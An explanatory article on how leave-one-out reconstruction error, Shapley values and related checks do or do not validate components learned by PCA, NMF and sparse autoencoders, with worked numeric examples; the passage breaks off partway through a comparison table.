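# How leave-one-out tests, Shapley values and shuffle controls validate learned components

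## What a learned factorisation is and why a good fit is not enough

A factorisation approximates a large table of measurements by the product of two simpler tables. Scientists use factorisations when they have measured many things and suspect that a few shared patterns explain the measurements. The table might hold the firing of brain cells during a task, the votes of US states over several decades, or the activations of a neural network, which are the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a text. A computer learns both simpler tables from the data. The computer will find patterns in almost any data, so researchers need a way to tell whether the patterns are real. Three common checks are leave-one-out tests, Shapley values and shuffle controls.

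### A table with two patterns in it

Here are four units, measured in four samples. A unit is one measured thing, such as a brain cell, and a sample is one moment or one input.

| Y | sample 1 | sample 2 | sample 3 | sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| unit 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| unit 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| unit 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Unit 2 is always double unit 1, and unit 4 is the sum of units 1 and 3 except in sample 2. Two patterns are therefore nearly enough to rebuild the table. Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Integration of Labels across Categories for Component Identification (MILCCI)*, write such a model as Y = AΦ + ε, where ε is noise. For this table A and Φ could be:

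| A | component 1 | component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| unit 2 | 2 | 0 |
| unit 3 | 0 | 1 |
| unit 4 | 1 | 1 |

| Φ | sample 1 | sample 2 | sample 3 | sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trace 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| trace 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In general Y has N rows (units) and T columns (samples), and there are K components. Component k consists of a column a_k of A, which gives how strongly each unit takes part, and a row φ_k of Φ, called the trace, which gives the component's activity in each sample. A row of A is a unit profile, which gives one unit's strength in each component. Unit 4, for example, belongs equally to both components. Multiplying a column by its trace gives an N by T matrix C_k = a_kφ_k, the contribution of component k, and AΦ is the sum of these contributions.

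For unit 4 in sample 2, the model gives 1×1 + 1×2 = 3, but the data have 4. The residual R = Y − AΦ is therefore 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared entries of R, which is 1 here (some authors use the average instead). Many papers report explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error of a model that always predicts each unit's mean. Predicting the means gives an error of 34.75, so the explained variance is about 0.97.

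### Three methods that fit this form

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a vision model, expresses several popular methods as the same problem of finding the two tables whose product has the lowest squared error. The methods differ in the constraints they put on the tables.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each unit's mean. It then requires the columns of A to be at right angles to each other and orders the components so that each accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible.

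Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in A and Φ, so components can add to each other but never cancel. In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran it with 49 components on 13,232 photographs of faces, treating each pixel as a unit and each photograph as a sample. The components were recognisable parts of faces, a result Lee and Seung had made famous in 1999.

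A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on the activations of a larger network. Its encoder turns a vector of activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a learned direction and adds up the results, plus a constant, to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the squared error while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active directions small. One direction together with its activation is a latent, the SAE's version of a component. In a language model, the units are the coordinates of the activation vector and the samples are tokens, the word pieces that make up the text. Latent k has decoder direction a_k and activation φ_k across tokens.

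SAEs usually have far more components than units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, 32 latents for every unit, and let between 80 and 320 of them be active per token. A good fit is an achievement only because the number of active latents is limited. Without that limit, each unit could have its own component and a perfect fit would be trivial.

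### Three things "real" can mean

Someone who calls a component real may be making any of three claims.

The dependence claim is that the units vary together more than unrelated units would. In the small table, unit 2 follows unit 1 exactly, and component 1 captures this relationship.

The generation claim is that the component matches something that helped produce the data. Chemistry provides clear cases, because each compound in a sample has its own spectrum. Fu and colleagues recount that chemists in the 1990s found that the components of their measurements were the spectra of the compounds in their samples. Anyone with a pure specimen of a compound can check whether a component matches its spectrum.

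The use claim applies to systems that compute something. The claim is that the network itself relies on the component, so changing the component's activity would change what the network then does.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose two compounds always occur in the same proportion. Their spectra rise and fall together, so a factorisation will merge them into a single component. The dependence is real, but the component matches neither compound. Slow trends can also create components that group unrelated units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes what a network encodes from what it uses. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can read out information that the network never uses.

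### Error falls with every component, even on noise

Low reconstruction error is not enough to support even the dependence claim, because adding components can lower the error. A model with K + 1 components can match any model with K components if its extra column is zero, so the best achievable error never rises as K grows. Owen and Perry (2009) point out in *Bi-Cross-Validation of the SVD and the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that once K reaches the smaller of N and T, the singular value decomposition (the calculation behind PCA) reproduces the table exactly, including its noise.

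The components of pure noise also differ in strength. Perry (2009), in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*, gives the exact result that PCA on independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance returns components with strictly decreasing strength and uniformly random directions. In a 100 by 100 table of such noise, the first component takes roughly 4 per cent of the total variance, about four times the average share. A plot of component strengths will therefore slope downwards, and a reader looking for a few strong patterns followed by a tail can usually find them.

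Testing the model on new samples, the standard check for overfitting, fails here. *Noise2Self* (2019) notes that extra principal components improve the fit even on held-out samples. To score a new sample, the analyst must estimate how active each component is in it, using the same numbers the model is supposed to predict. Adding components gives the analyst more directions to combine, so the closest approximation never gets worse.

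Owen and Perry avoid this problem by hiding some units in some samples. They fit the components to the units and samples outside the hidden block, then predict the hidden entries from the other units in the same samples. Independent noise in one unit does not help predict noise in another, so superfluous components can make these predictions worse. In their simulations, hiding half the rows and half the columns worked well. The method tests for dependence between units, but it misses a pattern that lies entirely inside the hidden block, because nothing outside the block can predict it. For PCA, the method also helps only with choosing the number of components, because it depends on the fitted product AΦ, and many different pairs of tables have the same product.

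### The same fit from different components

Take any K by K matrix M that has an inverse. Since M times M⁻¹ changes nothing,

AΦ = (AM)(M⁻¹Φ).

The new pair of tables fits the data exactly as well as the old one. Let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that M⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The small example becomes:

| AM | component 1 | component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| unit 2 | 2 | 2 |
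| unit 3 | 0 | 1 |
| unit 4 | 1 | 2 |

| M⁻¹Φ | sample 1 | sample 2 | sample 3 | sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trace 1 | 3 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| trace 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

For unit 4 in sample 2, the model now gives 1×(−1) + 2×2, which is 3 again. Every other entry also agrees, and the explained variance is still 0.97. But units 1 and 3, which had no component in common before, now share component 2, which includes all four units. If the units were brain cells, one analyst would report two groups that share only cell 4, and another would report a group of three cells and a group of all four. The contributions C₁ and C₂ have also changed, although their sum has not, so the effect of deleting "component 1" depends on which factorisation the analyst happened to get.

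Constraints narrow the choice. NMF rules out this M because the new first trace contains negative numbers. It also rules out every other M here except those that only reorder or rescale the components, which Fu and colleagues regard as harmless. Units 1 and 3 each belong to only one component, so every entry of M must be non-negative. Samples 1 and 3 each have only one active component, so every entry of M⁻¹ must be non-negative too. Only matrices that reorder or rescale the components satisfy both conditions. Without samples 1 and 3, though, the matrix with rows (1, ½) and (0, 1) would also be allowed, and it would change the first trace from (1, 2) to (0, 1.5). The uniqueness of an NMF therefore depends on the data, and the conditions for it are computationally hard to check in general, according to *Nonnegative matrix factorization with side information for time series recovery and prediction*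 (2017).

A constraint can also lead to the wrong answer. The two columns of the original A are not at right angles, so PCA could never return them, even if they had generated the data.

In SAEs, this problem appears as differences between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2, where an average latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. The directions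 in that unstable group still covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this shared region in its own way, which would correspond to replacing A with AM. However, the region's effective dimension is around 60 per cent of that of the whole space, so a fair amount of overlap would occur by chance.

The ambiguity would remain even if every run learned the same dictionary of directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, a second encoder can reach the same accuracy while activating different latents on the same inputs. They treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, because runs that disagree cannot all be right. But runs can also agree when there is no structure to find, as when PCA returns the same components every time it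 is run on the same table of noise.

More data does not always help identify the right model. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example with two possible observations, u and v. In one model, hidden cause a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u with probability 2/3 and v otherwise, while cause b occurs the rest of the time and always produces v. In a second model, causes c and d are equally likely, c always produces u and d always produces v. Both models produce u half the time and v half the time, so no number of observations could tell them apart. But when v is observed, a and b are equally likely causes under the first model, while d is certain under the second.

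Low error is therefore weak evidence for the generation claim, and Korznikov and colleagues show that SAEs can fit synthetic data well while missing most of the true features. Low error also doesn't establish the use claim, because reconstruction error depends only on Y, A and Φ. If an engineer replaced all the later layers of the network with layers that ignore component 1, the error would stay the same.

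### Removing parts and comparing with chance

The checks rely on ablation and null models. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a model, often by setting it to zero, to see what changes. A null model is a randomised version of the data, the factorisation or the network that lacks the structure being tested.

The best-known lesson about null models comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests and some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking analyses of neural networks the same way, by running the complete analysis on a network with random weights to see whether it still produces an explanation.

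The p-value for such a comparison is the probability of a result at least as good as the real one if the null model were true. Mudrik and colleagues estimate it as the fraction of randomised versions that fit at least as well as the original, so if 3 out of 1,000 do, p is 0.003. A small p-value is evidence against that particular null model. It is not the probability that the component is unreal, and it may be weak evidence about generation or use if the null model differs from the data in some less interesting way.

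A leave-one-out test ablates one unit or component and measures how much the error rises. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the improvement from adding a part to the model, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. A shuffle control randomly reorders values in the data or in the learned tables and compares the resulting fit with the original.

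## What leave-one-out reconstruction error measures

In a leave-one-out test, the analyst deletes a unit by setting its row of A to zero, or deletes a component by subtracting C_k from the approximation. An exact formula gives the resulting rise in error in each case, and both formulas mostly measure size.

### Removing a unit

Write Y_n for row n of the data, A_n for the profile of unit n (row n of A), and ‖·‖² for the sum of squared entries, which engineers call energy. The reconstruction error has one term per unit, ‖Y_n − A_nΦ‖². Setting A_n to zero turns that term into ‖Y_n‖² and leaves every other term alone, so

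rise for unit n = ‖Y_n‖² − ‖Y_n − A_nΦ‖².

No other unit appears in the formula. The rise is the unit's energy minus whatever the model had failed to explain. For the four-unit table used earlier, where the total error was 1, the results are:

| | energy | error before removal | rise | fraction explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 1.00 |
| unit 2 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 1.00 |
| unit 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 1.00 |
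| unit 4 | 50 | 1 | 49 | 0.98 |

Units 1 and 2 follow exactly the same pattern, but unit 2 scores four times as high because its numbers are twice as large. Recording unit 2 on a scale that halves its numbers would lower its score to 14 without changing its relationship to anything else.

The ranking can therefore put a badly fitted unit above a perfectly fitted one. Suppose one unit has energy 100 and the model explains half of it, while another has energy 4 and the model explains all of it. The first scores 50 and the second scores 4. Dividing each rise by the unit's own energy gives 0.5 and 1, which better measures how well the model describes each unit.

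Some of the energy may come from a unit's average level rather than its variation. Unit 1 has the values 3, 1, 0 and 2. Predicting zero for each value gives a total squared error of 14, while predicting the mean of 1.5 gives 5, so most of the unit's score comes from its average level. An analyst who cares about changes over time should subtract the means first or replace the deleted part with its mean.

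A high score is not evidence for the dependence claim, that units vary together. Suppose we fit one principal component to five units with zero means. Four units share a pattern and have energy 4 each, while the fifth has energy 100 and is unrelated to the others. The component that removes the most error reconstructs only the fifth unit, so that unit scores 100 and the four that vary together score zero.

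### Removing a component

Without component k, the residual becomes R + C_k. Expanding the square gives

rise for component k = ‖R + C_k‖² − ‖R‖² = ‖C_k‖² + 2⟨R, C_k⟩,

where ⟨R, C_k⟩ means multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the products. At a least-squares fit this second term is zero. If it were positive, making the component slightly stronger would lower the error, and if it were negative, making it slightly weaker would. Neither can be possible at the best fit. The argument covers PCA and NMF, because strengthening or weakening a component breaks neither method's constraints. Methods that penalise large values hold components below their least-squares size, which tends to make the second term positive and the rise a little larger than ‖C_k‖².

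The remaining term, ‖C_k‖², equals ‖a_k‖² times ‖φ_k‖². It is large when many units take part strongly or when the trace is large, whether or not the component corresponds to anything.

In the four-unit example, component 1 scores 86 and component 2 scores 46. The example's tables use round numbers that are not quite a least-squares fit, so the second term adds 2 and 4 respectively. The second pair of tables from the earlier section, AM and M⁻¹Φ, has the same product, but its components score 160 and 218. Deleting both components raises the error by only 140 in either version, so each component of the second version appears to contribute more than the whole model.

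The cause is cancellation. For unit 2 in sample 3, the second version's components contribute −8 and +8, which sum to zero, so deleting either one leaves the other uncancelled. The unit scores don't have this problem because they depend only on the product A_nΦ, which is the same in both versions. They add up to exactly 140.

Cancellation can also make a component's "explained variance" negative. Subtracting the second version's component 1 from the data raises the energy from 141 to 219. Users of brain-recording software see the same effect in independent component analysis, a factorisation whose components can overlap. In the forum thread *Variance of ICA Components*, one user asks how removing a component could increase the variance, and a reply confirms that it can.

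Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, work out a simple case. A signal of size a points in one direction, and two latents rebuild it. Each is tilted away from that direction by an angle θ, on opposite sides, so their sideways parts cancel. Deleting both latents leaves a squared error of a², while deleting one leaves a²/(4cos²θ). With no tilt, deleting one leaves a quarter as much error as deleting both. At 60 degrees the two errors are equal, and at 80 degrees deleting one leaves about eight times as much error as deleting both.

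Delisle and Tan found signs of this in language models. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction, because a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens. Many SAEs rebuilt that direction from dozens of latents whose parts in other directions could cancel, and the latents used differed between training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent perpendicular to the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the harm to predictions caused by removing the whole latent, which supports the cancellation explanation.

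The model did predict worse in these experiments, but the top of the ranking mostly reflected how a particular SAE had happened to divide one large signal. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models.

### Why noise gets a positive score

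No component of a least-squares fit can score below zero on the data used to fit it, because ‖C_k‖² is a sum of squares. Units cannot score below zero on that data either, because the fitting algorithm could have produced a profile of zeros, so the fitted profile cannot have a higher reconstruction error than zeros would.

Deleting a component also raises the error when the data are pure noise. In the 100 by 100 table of noise from the previous section, the first principal component accounted for about 4 per cent of the total energy. If each entry has variance 1, the total energy is about 10,000, so deleting that component raises the error by about 400. That is an average of 4 per unit, whereas a trace chosen before seeing the data would explain only about 1 per unit. An analyst therefore can't tell whether the table has any structure from finding that every unit and every component "contributes".

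Scores can be negative on held-out samples. Suppose a unit is pure noise, but the fit gave it a weight of 0.2 on a trace with energy 100. In the training data, its score is 0.2² × 100 = 4. In new samples, the unit's noise is unrelated to the trace, so adding 0.2 times the trace to the unit's prediction makes the prediction worse on average. If the new trace also has energy 100, the expected score is −4.

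As with Owen and Perry's hidden blocks, this works only if the analyst estimates the new trace from other units. One positive held-out score is weak evidence because it could be luck, but consistently negative scores are good evidence that the fitted weight is harmful.

### What refitting changes

So far the remaining parts have stayed exactly as they were. The alternative is to let them adjust after the deletion.

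Suppose a model reproduces a pattern u perfectly with two identical components, each contributing u/2. If the analyst deletes one without refitting the other, half the pattern is missing and the error rises by ¼‖u‖². If the analyst refits the remaining component, it doubles in strength and the error does not rise. Deleting both raises the error by ‖u‖² in either case. The two separate scores therefore add up to half of the pair's contribution without refitting, and to zero with it.

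Most components overlap only partly. Starting from a least-squares fit, keep the other traces fixed and let the units choose new weights on them. The cost of losing component k is then

‖a_k‖²‖φ_k‖²(1 − ρ²),

where ρ² is the fraction of the energy in φ_k that the other traces can reproduce. Without refitting the factor (1 − ρ²) is absent. If the other traces can reproduce 81 per cent of a trace, refitting cuts its score to 19 per cent of the original value.

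In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022), Gao, Stevens and colleagues derive the matching result for linear regression, where the parts are input variables. They compare retraining the model without a variable to "dropout", which keeps the trained model and replaces the variable with its mean. Dropout gives the squared coefficient times the variable's full variance, while retraining counts only the variance that the other variables cannot predict. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) describes dropout as a faster way to estimate a score similar to the retrained one, but the two scores can differ greatly when variables are strongly correlated.

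Gao and colleagues consider dropout best for measuring how much a variable affects a trained model, and retraining the way to measure how much it matters for the outcome itself. For a factorisation, deleting a component without refitting measures how much the present approximation relies on it, while deleting it and refitting measures what it supplies that the others could not. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, consider measures of what a variable adds beyond the others right for selecting features or compressing data, where shared information is redundant, but a poor fit for explaining which of several correlated measurements carry a signal, since they may all carry it.

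Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance* that a variable with a large coefficient gets a refitted score of zero if another variable duplicates it perfectly, so a user could wrongly conclude that the outcome does not depend on it. They recommend dividing the score by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables cannot predict, which in a linear model recovers the squared coefficient. This correction does not carry over well to factorisations, because it would return ‖a_k‖², which an analyst can make any size by multiplying the column and dividing the trace by the same number.

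Factorisation also differs from regression because it learns its traces, whereas in regression the remaining variables are fixed and only their coefficients change. A complete refit can therefore bring a deleted component back. For example, if a table has two principal components with energies 100 and 1, deleting the first without refitting raises the error by 100. If the analyst then fits a new one-component model from scratch, it recovers the strong component, and the error is only 1 higher than with both components. Deleting the weak component and starting again gives the same model and the same error. A complete refit thus measures the value of having K components instead of K − 1, and gives every component the same score. To compare components, the analyst has to hold the surviving traces (or the surviving columns of A) fixed and refit only the other table.

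Holding one table fixed also makes refitting fast, because finding the other table is then ordinary regression. Gao and colleagues had to devise an approximation for neural networks, where retraining once per variable can take too much computation. Some factorisation software reports a statistic of each kind. Eigenvector's *MCR and PARAFAC Variance Captured* defines "Fit" as a component's own energy relative to the energy of the data, and "Unique Fit" as the same ratio after making the components orthogonal to each other. A large gap between the two means the components overlap.

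Refitting also reduces the credit given to spurious components, but doesn't eliminate it. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that, without refitting, deleting any variable the model uses will raise the loss, even if the variable has no place in the true relationship, and concludes that only a full refit is guaranteed to avoid this. With limited data, though, a component fitted to noise still slightly lowers the error on that data, and the refitted model loses that gain. So although refitting removes credit for duplication, held-out data are still needed to remove credit for overfitting.

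### The trouble with percentages

Researchers often report the rise as a percentage of the original error. Mudrik and colleagues do this for US states in their voting data, setting each state's profile to zero without refitting. Dividing by the original error keeps the ranking within one model but makes comparisons between models misleading. A rise of 0.1 is 10 per cent of an original error of 1.0 but 100 per cent of an original error of 0.1. The second percentage is higher because the rest of the model fits better, not because the part is more important.

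In the four-unit example, the baseline error is 1, so the units' scores become 1,400, 5,600, 2,100 and 4,900 per cent. If the model had fitted perfectly, the baseline error would have been 0 and all four percentages would have been infinite.

The average percentage across units depends only on the overall fit and the number of units. The unit scores add up to ‖Y‖² − ‖R‖², so if the model explains a fraction F of the energy, the percentages add up to 100 × F/(1 − F). With 50 units, the average is 18 per cent per unit when the model explains 90 per cent of the energy, and 198 per cent when it explains 99 per cent. Adding components until the fit improves from 90 to 99 per cent therefore raises the average unit's "contribution" elevenfold, even if the extra components fit only noise.

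*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises reporting the absolute effect before the relative effect. Its running example compares two rules for scheduling computer jobs. As the load rises, the better rule's reduction in waiting time grows from 63 to 92 per cent, which sounds modest, while the absolute reduction grows from 6 to 71 units of time. For a leave-one-out test, this means reporting the rise in error and the baseline error, and then the fraction of each unit's own energy that the model explains.

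Learned components can also explain a high percentage of the total variance and still fit poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in the activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction. The SAEs left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Where the check is useful

An analyst looking for units that dominate a fit needs a measure of size. In the earlier five-unit example, a score of 100 for one unit and zero for the rest would be a clear sign that the component describes only one unit. Refitting without that unit confirms this, because the component switches to the pattern shared by the other four and their error falls from 16 to zero. If the components barely change after such a refit, the large unit was not dominating the fit. When a unit does dominate, a common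 remedy is to rescale the units to equal energy before fitting, although this also amplifies units that are mostly noise.

The check also finds dead components. A component whose trace is zero in every sample scores exactly zero, and deleting it doesn't change the approximation. SAEs commonly contain latents that are dead or nearly so. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, a median of 2,864 of the 3,072 latents were active often enough to count as alive. But a low score alone doesn't prove that a latent is useless, because the score is summed over samples. A latent that contributes energy 50 on each of 10 tokens scores 500, half as much as one that contributes 0.01 on each of 100,000 tokens. Dividing the score by the number of tokens on which the latent is active separates rare latents from weak ones.

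A redundant component has a high score without refitting and a score near zero with refitting. The analyst can delete one such component, but has to recalculate the scores before deleting another. If two components are identical, for example, both refitted scores are zero until one is deleted, and then the other's score rises to ‖u‖². Krishnamachari makes the related point that removing parts from an engineering system one at a time does not show that the parts are independent.

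## What Shapley values add to leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores for components rarely add up to the total the model explains. In the four-unit example, the two components explain 140 together, but their scores add up to 132 with the first pair of tables and 378 with the second. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the more general problem of how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally.

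### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the amount of error that a model removes when it contains only the set S of its K parts. Start from an empty model and add the parts one by one in some order, noting how much v rises when part k arrives. The Shapley value of part k is the average of that rise over all K! possible orders:

s_k = (1/K!) Σ [v(P ∪ {k}) − v(P)].

The sum runs over the orders, and P is the set of components that arrive before k. In a random order, k is equally likely to arrive in any of the K positions, so the rise when it arrives last, which is the leave-one-out contribution, has a weight of 1/K. With ten components, that is a tenth of the total weight, and the other nine tenths go to the rises from adding k to smaller models.

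Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, give the four axioms behind the formula:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v for the full model.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same value.
- Dummy player: a part that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two scores, such as the error removed in the first and second halves of the samples, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two.

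Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. Leave-one-out scores satisfy all of them except efficiency, so the benefit of switching to Shapley values is that the scores add up to the total.

### Estimating the average from random orders

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^K subsets, which is about a million for 20 parts and a billion for 30. The usual shortcut, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) describe in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, is to draw m random orders and average each part's rise in v over them. Each order takes K evaluations of v and gives one rise for every part. The typical error is proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

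Within any single order, the rises add up to v for the full model. The estimates therefore have the right total even when m is 1 and the individual values are far off, so a correct total does not show that the analyst has sampled enough orders.

The amount of computation depends mostly on whether each evaluation involves refitting. For regression, where v is the best prediction that a subset of the variables allows, Williamson and Feng (2020) prove in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* that the number of sampled subsets only has to grow in proportion to the number of observations. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that this can still mean training thousands of models when the dataset is large. Musco and Witter, in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, get provably accurate estimates from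 a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of parts. Their method has about half the error of the implementation in a widely used software library.

None of this is necessary for a factorisation under squared error without refitting, because the unit values and component values have exact formulas.

### Over units, the two scores are identical

With the traces held fixed, a unit's contribution does not depend on which other units are in the model. Adding the unit therefore removes the same amount of error in every order, so its Shapley value equals its leave-one-out score. Sampling a thousand orders for the four-unit example gives the same four numbers each time. This applies to any table, including the US voting data that Mudrik and colleagues analysed.

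If software returns different numbers for the two scores, the calculations must differ in some other way. The software may measure error in a way that isn't a sum over units, for example by taking the square root of the total error. Adding unit 1 to an empty model would then lower the error from 11.87 to 11.27, a gain of 0.6, while adding it last would lower the error from 3.87 to 1, a gain of 2.9.

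The software may instead refit the traces for every subset. In the earlier table of five units, four units with energy 4 each share a pattern, and a fifth, unrelated unit has energy 100. If the software fits one principal component to each subset, a unit from the group of four raises the explained energy by 4 when it is added before the large unit and by nothing when it is added afterwards, so its Shapley value is 2. The large unit gets the remaining 92. With the same refitting, the leave-one-out scores are 0 for each of the four and 84 for the large unit.

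Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state a proposition that is too broad as a theorem and seems to contradict the equality over units. They claim that, outside a degenerate case, leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values for any choice of players and payoff. In their proof, they write the Shapley value as 1/n of the leave-one-out score (for n players) plus a remainder from the orders in which the player does not arrive last, and conclude that the two scores must differ whenever the remainder is not zero. But if a player adds the same amount in every order, the remainder is (n − 1)/n of the leave-one-out score, and the two scores are equal. Game theorists call a game additive if this is true of every player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example themselves, in which each player's Shapley value is the amount of "attention flow" passing through it in a language model, and blocking one player leaves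 the others' flows unchanged. The proposition is still a good rule of thumb for games in which the players interact.

### Over components, Shapley values add the overlap

Components do interact, because squared error depends on the square of their sum. Without refitting, adding component k to a set P raises v by

2⟨Y, C_k⟩ − ‖C_k‖² − 2 Σ ⟨C_j, C_k⟩,

where the sum runs over the components j in P. Any other component arrives before k in exactly half of the orders. Averaging therefore halves the last term and extends the sum to all the other components. Since all the contributions together make up AΦ, the result simplifies to

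s_k = ⟨C_k, Y⟩ + ⟨C_k, R⟩.

At a least-squares fit the second term is zero, as in the leave-one-out formula, which leaves

s_k = ⟨C_k, Y⟩ = ‖C_k‖² + Σ ⟨C_j, C_k⟩,

with the sum now over every j other than k. The first term is the leave-one-out contribution, so the two scores differ by the component's total overlap with the rest of the model.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues derived the same formula for how much each asset contributes to the variance of a portfolio. An asset's Shapley value is its covariance with the whole portfolio, which is much faster to compute than an average over orders. In their game, the value of a set of assets is its variance, while here the value of a set of components is the error it removes. At a least-squares fit, a component's contribution in one game equals its contribution in the other with the order reversed, so averaging over all orders gives the same Shapley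 values.

The overlap ⟨C_j, C_k⟩ equals (a_j·a_k)(φ_j·φ_k). It is zero if the two components have no units in common or if their traces are unrelated. In PCA every overlap is zero, so Shapley values and leave-one-out scores agree. In NMF no overlap can be negative, so a component's Shapley value is never below its leave-one-out score. In models that allow negative values and non-orthogonal components, the Shapley value can be higher or lower than the leave-one-out score.

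Suppose a least-squares fit has two components with ‖C_1‖² = 4 and ‖C_2‖² = 1. Together they explain 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 if their overlap is +1, and 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 if it is −1.

| overlap | component | error removed when added first | error removed when added last (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

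The leave-one-out scores are 4 and 1 in both cases, so they add up to 5. The components' combined contribution is 7 in the first case and 3 in the second, and the Shapley values add up to those totals.

In the last row, component 2 has a Shapley value of zero, but deleting it would raise the error by 1. On its own, component 2 makes the approximation worse by 1. Once component 1 is in place, component 2 corrects part of component 1's error and improves the approximation by 1. The Shapley value averages these two effects. With an overlap of −1.5, the value would be −0.5, and deleting the component would still raise the error by 1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues explain negative values in a portfolio as a reward for hedging, since an asset that falls when the others rise reduces the total risk. Leave-one-out is the right score for deciding what to delete because it is the change in error that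 the deletion will cause.

The formula also gives a quick test of sampling software. In an order and its reverse, every other component comes before k once and after k once. Averaging each component's contribution over the two orders therefore gives the exact Shapley values, and a program that returns anything else is either refitting or measuring something other than squared error.

Shapley values do better than leave-one-out when components cancel. In Delisle and Tan's example, two tilted latents together rebuild one signal, and deleting one can leave far more error than deleting both. Each latent's Shapley value is half the signal's energy at any tilt, because the two latents are symmetric and their values must add up to the total.

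Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that, in a variance game, merging several players into one gives the merged player the sum of their Shapley values. Suppose a large dictionary splits one component into ten equal copies that overlap with nothing else. Each copy's leave-one-out score is 1 per cent of the original's, but its Shapley value is 10 per cent of the original's, so only the Shapley values add up to the original's.

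### Who gets credit for shared information

Refitting changes the game again. For a table with just one unit, the two-component example gives these scores when the analyst refits the weights for every subset:

| overlap | component | leave-one-out, refitted | Shapley value, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 3 | 4.625 |
| +1 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.375 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 2.625 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

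The Shapley values still add up to 7 and 3, but none can be negative, because a refitted model can ignore a component that doesn't help. Statisticians use this version for regression, with input variables in place of traces, but they disagree about whether it handles correlated variables properly.

Verdinelli and Wasserman test both scores of X₁'s importance on the model Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise, where every variable has variance 1. The variables are either independent or all identical.

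| case | coefficients | variables | leave-one-out, refitted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only X₁ matters (γ = 0) | independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | only X₁ matters (γ = 0) | identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | only the others matter (β = 0) | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | only the others matter (β = 0) | identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

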